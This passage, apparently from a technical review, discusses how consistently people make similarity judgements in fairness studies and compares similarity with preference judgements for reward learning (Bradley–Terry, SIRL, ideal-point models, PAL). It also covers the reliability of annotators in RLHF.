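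Kappa was 0.549 for the African-American defendants and 0.512 for the Caucasian ones. If half of all the answers were "similar", P_e would be 0.5, and two annotators would have agreed on about 77 and 76 per cent of pairs of defendants, respectively. When ten annotators split nine to one, 80 per cent of the possible pairs of annotators agree, and when they split eight to two, 64 per cent do. People therefore agreed well beyond chance, but for a typical pair of defendants, one or two annotators still disagreed with the rest.

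Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority answers for each population, then ran a second study on how differently a program may score similar defendants. Thirty Black respondents judged pairs of African-American defendants, and 30 White respondents judged pairs of Caucasian defendants. Each person saw 200 pairs that were close according to the fitted distance, along with two risk scores, and said whether the gap between the scores was acceptable.

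| | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps judged acceptable | 42% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Median gap that a person accepts half the time | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median cutoff below which a person accepts at least 90% of gaps | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Middle half of people's cutoffs | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |

The median cutoffs differ by 0.025, which suggests that the White respondents tolerated larger gaps, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. People within each panel differ by much more. By resampling the respondents, Shah estimated that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.035 in the opposite direction to 0.075 in the same direction. When Shah shuffled people between the panels at random, a difference at least as large as the observed one appeared about 10 per cent of the time.

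Even a clearer difference wouldn't show that Black and White people have different standards. The two panels judged different defendants, and Shah selected each set using a different fitted distance. Either the defendants or the selection could explain a difference in tolerance. Having both panels judge the same pairs would separate these explanations from a difference in standards.

The instructions may also have affected the answers. They told respondents that an earlier phase had confirmed the defendants were similar, but the fitted distance had selected the pairs and could be wrong about some of them. A respondent who thought two defendants were quite different might have accepted a large gap for that reason.

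Even a well-measured tolerance may not protect people from unequal decisions. Shah took a program whose scores for similar defendants were too far apart in 22 per cent of sampled pairs, and moved every score nine-tenths of the way to 0.5. After that, none of the pairs were too far apart, but every decision at a cutoff of 0.5 stayed the same. Two similar defendants who had scored 0.55 and 0.45 would now score 0.505 and 0.495, still on opposite sides of the cutoff.

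### Whose judgements count

Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. Researchers can at least make the choice reversible by learning a separate distance from each arbiter and then combining the distances. They can then add or remove an arbiter without repeating the others' work.

How to combine the arbiters' distances is also a moral choice. Suppose one arbiter puts two applicants 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.3 apart. Using 0.1 satisfies both arbiters, while using 0.3 satisfies only the second. But always using the smallest distance can force a program to treat nearly everyone alike.

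An example from Shah shows how combining such requirements can force much larger changes to scores. Five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. One standard treats the first and second people as similar, and also the third and fourth. Another treats the second and third as similar, and also the fourth and fifth. A program can satisfy either standard alone without moving any score by more than 0.1. To satisfy both, it has to bring the first and last scores within 0.2 of each other, which means moving each of them by 0.4.

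Choosing arbiters who agree would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show that their standard is fair. Kappa measures whether people give the same answers, and people who share a prejudice will agree because of it. Lahoti and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a person to compare African-American defendants with others without bringing in historical bias. Ilvento would be more worried if arbiters never disagreed, and sees disputes about specific pairs as a useful starting point for discussion.

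Changing the information people see can reveal a bias they share. Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, should affect a particular judgement. If they say no, other arbiters can judge the same pair with that attribute removed or changed, and a different answer suggests that the attribute affected the original judgement. Shah's first study left race off the cards, but the heading of the task still named the population. Showing the same cards under the other heading would have tested whether race affected the answers.

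## Similarity judgements and preference judgements compared

Developers of language models and robots often want a system to behave in ways people like, but nobody can write a formula for such behaviour. So they show people two outputs, such as two answers to the same request, and ask which is better. They use these preference judgements to train a reward model, which scores any output, and then adjust the system until its outputs score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

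The usual link between scores and answers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

e^(R(A))/(e^(R(A)) + e^(R(B))) = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, people should prefer A 73 per cent of the time. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer the person gave, so it is 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. Only the difference between rewards affects the loss, so adding 10 to every reward does not change it.

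This formula gives two outputs equal rewards whenever answers split evenly, whatever the reason. People may find the outputs equally good, half may strongly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody may have an opinion and everyone may be answering at random.

### What each kind of answer determines

Two options can be equally good without being similar. Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Its owner wants it to keep the mug low, so that the mug survives a fall, and far from the laptop, in case of a spill. One path is low but passes close to the laptop. Another is high but stays far from it. If the owner cares equally about both risks, the two paths may be equally good, and a reward model should give them the same score, even though anyone asked about similarity would say they are very different.

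The difference matters when the owner's wishes change. If the mug is empty, the owner may want it close to the laptop to leave the rest of the table free, and the low path is then clearly better. This new preference can't be predicted from the old scores. A map that places paths by height and distance from the laptop would still be correct, and only the weights on those two features would need to change.

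Similarity judgements, by contrast, don't show which options people prefer. Swapping "better" and "worse" would reverse every preference judgement but leave every similarity judgement the same. So even a perfect map of how similar the paths are doesn't show which of them the owner wants.

Preferences also contain less information than similarity judgements. If a person's answers are consistent, at most 573 pairwise comparisons are needed to rank 100 paths from best to worst, and the remaining comparisons would add nothing. A complete set of triplet judgements about the same paths amounts to 100 rankings, each ordering the other paths by their closeness to one path. Much of that information is useless if a researcher only wants to find the best path for one person and one task.

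### Teaching a robot what matters

A network that learns rewards from raw descriptions of paths has to find the features that matter and also learn how a person weighs them. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, separate these two tasks. They argue that a network that learns both at once can easily rely on coincidences in its training data and then fail in new situations. Their method works as follows:

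1. Ask people odd-one-out questions about the robot's paths.
2. Train a network, φ, to turn each path into a short list of numbers, so that similar paths get similar lists.
3. Freeze φ, so that later training can't change it.
4. Show a person pairs of paths and ask which they prefer. Train a second network to turn φ's lists into rewards, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

The second step uses a triplet loss with two terms, because each odd-one-out answer yields two triplet judgements. If P and Q are the two similar paths, N is the odd one out and d is the squared distance between two lists, the loss is

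max(0, d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α) + max(0, d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α),

where α is the margin. P is the reference in the first term and Q in the second. Suppose α is 1, d(P, Q) is 4, d(P, N) is 2 and d(Q, N) is 6. The first term is 3 and the second is 0, because Q is already much closer to P than to N. Training therefore moves P towards Q and away from N.

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people in two environments. The easier was a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, where 19 numbers described each path. The harder was a seven-joint robot arm, where each path required 2,037 numbers. In both, four features determined all the simulated answers. The arm's features were its height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person.

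The researchers compared SIRL with networks trained on the same number of preference judgements, which came from one simulated person or were divided among 10 or 50. They also tested a network trained to compress and reconstruct paths without any human answers, and an untrained network with random parameters. They measured how well a simple linear formula could recover the four features from each network's lists, and how accurately reward models built on each network predicted preferences. For the second test, they used 20 new reward functions, with 10 to 190 preference judgements for each.

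In the grid, SIRL recovered the features better than all the alternatives, and 100 similarity questions were about as useful as 1,000 for predicting preferences. With the robot arm, reward models built on SIRL did no better than guessing when SIRL was trained on 100 questions. Starting SIRL from the network that had learned to reconstruct paths only made them as good as reward models built on that network alone. SIRL began to outperform the alternatives at 500 questions, and with 1,000 it predicted preferences best in both environments.

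The untrained network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. One reason may be that the answers were divided among the simulated people, so with 50 people, 1,000 questions gave only 20 answers each. SIRL avoids this problem because its similarity judgements don't depend on what anyone wants, so all of them can train the same network.

These simulations favour similarity questions in two ways. An odd-one-out answer can convey up to 1.6 bits and a preference judgement at most 1, so similarity questions can provide more information for the same number of questions. The simulated people also judged similarity by exactly the four features that determined their rewards. Real people may compare paths by something they don't care about, such as overall shape, or overlook features that matter to them.

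### Ten people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people from a university campus, most of them with technical backgrounds. The researchers simplified the robot-arm task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and explained both to the participants. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one shared network on all 1,000 answers. Each person then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the robot to stay high above the table, and answered 100 preference questions about it. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each person on 70 of these answers and tested it on the other 30.

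SIRL recovered the two features with about half the error of an untrained network. It also predicted preferences significantly better, but the improvement was much smaller than in the simulations. When the researchers trained the shared network on nine people's similarity answers, it helped predict the tenth person's preferences almost as well. A new user could therefore benefit without answering any similarity questions.

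The study compared SIRL only with the untrained network, which had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations. It doesn't show whether similarity questions are a better use of people's time than more preference questions, because each reward model built on SIRL used 100 similarity answers per person as well as the 70 preference answers, while the alternative used only the 70. A fairer test would have given the alternative 170 preference answers, or trained a shared network on preferences from all ten people.

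Using the same network for many tasks reduces the number of similarity questions per task. In the simulations, 1,000 similarity questions spread over 20 reward functions come to 50 for each. The similarity questions are worth asking if they save more than 50 preference questions per task, or if they make the rewards more accurate than 50 extra preference questions would.

Some participants struggled to trade off the two features when comparing paths. Suppose the first path matches the second in height and the third in distance from the laptop. To choose the more similar pair, a person has to decide which feature counts more, and someone worried about spills may give more weight to that distance. Similarity answers may therefore depend partly on preferences. The study is a weak test of this because the researchers had told people which features mattered. Some participants also found that the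 flat display was misleading and that their answers changed with the viewing angle.

### Preferences as triplets with a hidden reference

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950 that each person has an ideal point on a map of items and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. For example, someone who likes two spoons of sugar in their coffee best prefers one spoon to five. Tatli and colleagues point out that a preference judgement is therefore a triplet judgement in which the person answering takes the place of the reference item. The researcher learns that one spoon is closer to the reference than five, but doesn't know what the reference is.

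Under this model, people can agree about similarity while disagreeing about what is better. Someone who likes four spoons best prefers five spoons to just one, but can still agree that two spoons are more like one than like five. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this model if the reward is minus the squared distance from the person's ideal point, and it then becomes the formula for stochastic triplet embedding.

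Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, show how to learn the ideal point and a Mahalanobis distance at the same time. A person with ideal point u prefers x to y if

(x − u)ᵀM(x − u) < (y − u)ᵀM(y − u).

Multiplying out the left side gives xᵀMx − 2xᵀMu + uᵀMu, and the right side has the same form with y in place of x. The term uᵀMu appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

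xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2(x − y)ᵀMu < 0.

Suppose a person's ideal path is 2 units above the table and 5 from the laptop. Path x is at (4, 5) and path y is at (2, 8). If both features count equally, the squared distances from the ideal are 4 and 9, so the person prefers x. If M gives height four times the weight, the squared distances become 16 and 9, so the person prefers y. The formula gives 89 − 80 − 2 = 7, the difference between 16 and 9.

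M and u are both unknown, and multiplying them together makes the search harder. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, replace −2Mu with a single list of numbers, v. The rule becomes

xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)ᵀv < 0,

which contains no products of unknowns, so a program can search for M and v together without getting stuck in a poor solution. If M gives some weight to every direction, u then follows from M and v. If M ignores a feature, the answers can't show what level of that feature the person likes best, but that level doesn't affect their preferences either.

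An ideal point can be misleading when the features leave out something important. Xu and Davenport applied their method to 100 applicants to a PhD programme. They assumed that the department preferred applicants with fellowship offers to other admitted applicants, and both groups to rejected ones. Their method placed the ideal applicant at 162.5 out of 170 on a quantitative test and 4.7 out of 6 on a writing test. The department presumably didn't think less of applicants with higher scores. Xu and Davenport attribute such results to criteria missing from the data, since many rejected applicants had better test scores than some who received fellowships.

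### How many answers each person has to give

With d features, M has d(d + 1)/2 numbers to estimate and each ideal point has d. With ten features, that is 65 numbers for one person, so a researcher would need at least 65 answers from them, even if each answer gave the exact difference between the two squared distances. Canal and colleagues show that when people share the same M, the answers needed to learn it can be split among them. With exact answers, 55 people could give 11 each, ten for their own ideal point and one towards M.

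Real answers show only which item is closer, and some are wrong. Canal and colleagues prove that with such answers from K people, the number needed from each person grows with d + d²/K, ignoring constants and logarithms. If M has a low rank r and there are enough people, the number grows only with r.

*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if each person gives d answers or fewer, we generally can't learn anything about M from the answers, even if they are exact and infinitely many people take part. Each person adds d new unknowns, the numbers in v, so for any M we can find values of v that reproduce that person's d answers. In the example with ten features, 11 answers from each of 55 people are enough to learn M, but with only ten answers each, we would learn nothing about M from any number of people.

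Triplet questions don't have this problem because the reference item is known. If people share the same distance, each triplet judgement provides information about M, even if each person answers only one question. Similarity questions therefore have a clear advantage when a researcher can reach many people but ask each only a few questions.

Preferences are an exception when the items fall into simple groups. Suppose people compare shoes that differ only in price. Their answers depend only on their ideal price for such shoes, so two exact answers from a person are enough to learn something about the weight of price. Wang and colleagues combine many such groups, each of which gives information about the weight of one direction in the feature space. With ten features, they need at least 55 directions. In simulations with 80 directions, their method recovered M fairly well from two noisy choices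 per person.

Within one of these groups, however, choices without errors would show only where a person's ideal lies, not how much weight the direction has. The weight has to be estimated from how often people choose the item farther from their ideal, so the estimate depends on the assumed link between distance and error. Wang and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data.

A distance learned from preferences may also differ from the one people use to judge similarity. Canal and colleagues used preference judgements from 48 people who had each compared every pair of 37 colours. They described each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Colour scientists designed these coordinates so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different. A new distance learned from the preferences depended mostly on lightness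 and predicted preferences markedly better than the original distance. Learning it should hardly have helped if people judged preferences by the same distance as similarity.

A researcher who uses a distance learned from similarity judgements to locate people's ideal points should check that it also predicts preferences. In the colour data, when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions, sharing one distance gave slightly better predictions than learning a separate one for each person. With many more answers, separate distances did better, which suggests that people also differ in how much each feature matters to them.

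### Ideal points for language models

Political scientists have long used ideal points to represent voters (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to represent people who judge the outputs of language and image models. An existing model turns each output into a list of numbers, and another network, f, learns to map these lists into a space where distance reflects people's preferences.

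PAL doesn't learn each person's ideal point from scratch. It learns K prototype points, p₁ to p_K, and describes person i as a mixture of them:

a_i = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K,

where the weights are specific to that person, can't be negative and add up to 1. The predicted preference depends on which output f places closer to f(a_i). For a new person, the program keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights. In a second version, the ideal also depends on the request, since someone may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

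Chen and colleagues prove that the number of answers each person must give then grows with K instead of with the number of features. The proof covers a simple form of f and requires the number of people to grow with the square of the number of features. It also assumes that everyone is a mixture of the prototypes, so the program can't represent someone whose tastes aren't such a mixture.

The clearest results come from preferences that researchers constructed. In one test, a majority of simulated users always preferred the longer summary of a Reddit post, and a minority the shorter one. The table compares PAL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

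| Method | Accuracy for people in the training data | Accuracy for new people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DPO, adapted to five groups | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL used ten answers from each new person. That is enough when people differ only in whether they like long or short summaries, but real differences in taste are unlikely to be so simple.

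An earlier version of *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on real workers' preferences about Reddit summaries and found almost no benefit from using more than one prototype. Accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. Chen, Rege and colleagues suspect that strict instructions led people to apply the researchers' criteria instead of their own, which removed most differences between workers. But all these models did only slightly better than guessing, so they may also have been too weak to detect differences that did exist.

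PAL infers its map entirely from people's preferences between summaries. Judgements of which summaries are alike might help to build the map, as similarity judgements did for robot paths, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### How consistently people state preferences

Published figures for agreement on preferences vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), people compared pairs of language model answers and could declare a tie. Two people agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 samples, compared with 60 to 75 per cent in earlier work. If all the samples were equally hard, that agreement rate would mean each person gave the most popular answer about 89 per cent of the time.

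People agreed much less on open-ended requests, which have many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses and found that people often disagreed about which was better. By contrast, Chen and colleagues report 94 per cent agreement on 12,487 pairs of generated images that different people had judged in Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of preferences. The collection's validation and test sets contained no disagreements among 2,714 pairs, though the same agreement rate would predict about 150. Someone may have removed disputed pairs from these sets, which would make people's preferences look more uniform than they are.

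Disagreement is also common when people label one response at a time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators gave the same label in only about a quarter of cases.

People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59 per cent (17 of 29) where they had first called one response only slightly better, and 74 per cent for the other 46. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where people had said that one response was much better. This makes the test answers more reliable but leaves out close comparisons.

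These figures look worse than those for similarity. In Marti and colleagues' study of animals and politicians, people gave the same answer to 88 per cent of repeated similarity questions. The difference may have little to do with whether the question was about similarity or preference. People in that study saw the repeated questions within the same survey and may have remembered their answers, and names are much quicker to compare than long texts.

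*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers to preference questions don't express a preference. People asked for an opinion they don't have often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot, and it may change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be most stable when one response is clearly better, and least stable when the question involves contested values.

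Researchers tested how much annotator consistency matters using two collections in which people had rated responses rather than compared them. In one, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Researchers can therefore change what a model learns by choosing whose answers to keep. The new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because the annotators who remained may also have held different views from those removed.

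Preference questions can be vague in the same way as similarity questions. One person may take "more helpful" to mean more informative, while another takes it to mean more supportive. Ideal points could represent these two people separately, but Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question if people disagree only because they understood it differently.

The effort per question is also hard to compare. An odd-one-out question about language-model responses would make a person read three texts instead of two. That is 50 per cent more reading for an answer that can convey up to 58 per cent more information, so neither format has a clear advantage. The ten participants in the robot study answered both kinds of question about the same robot arm. Timing them and repeating some questions a few days later would have given a much fairer comparison of effort and consistency than any of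 the figures above.
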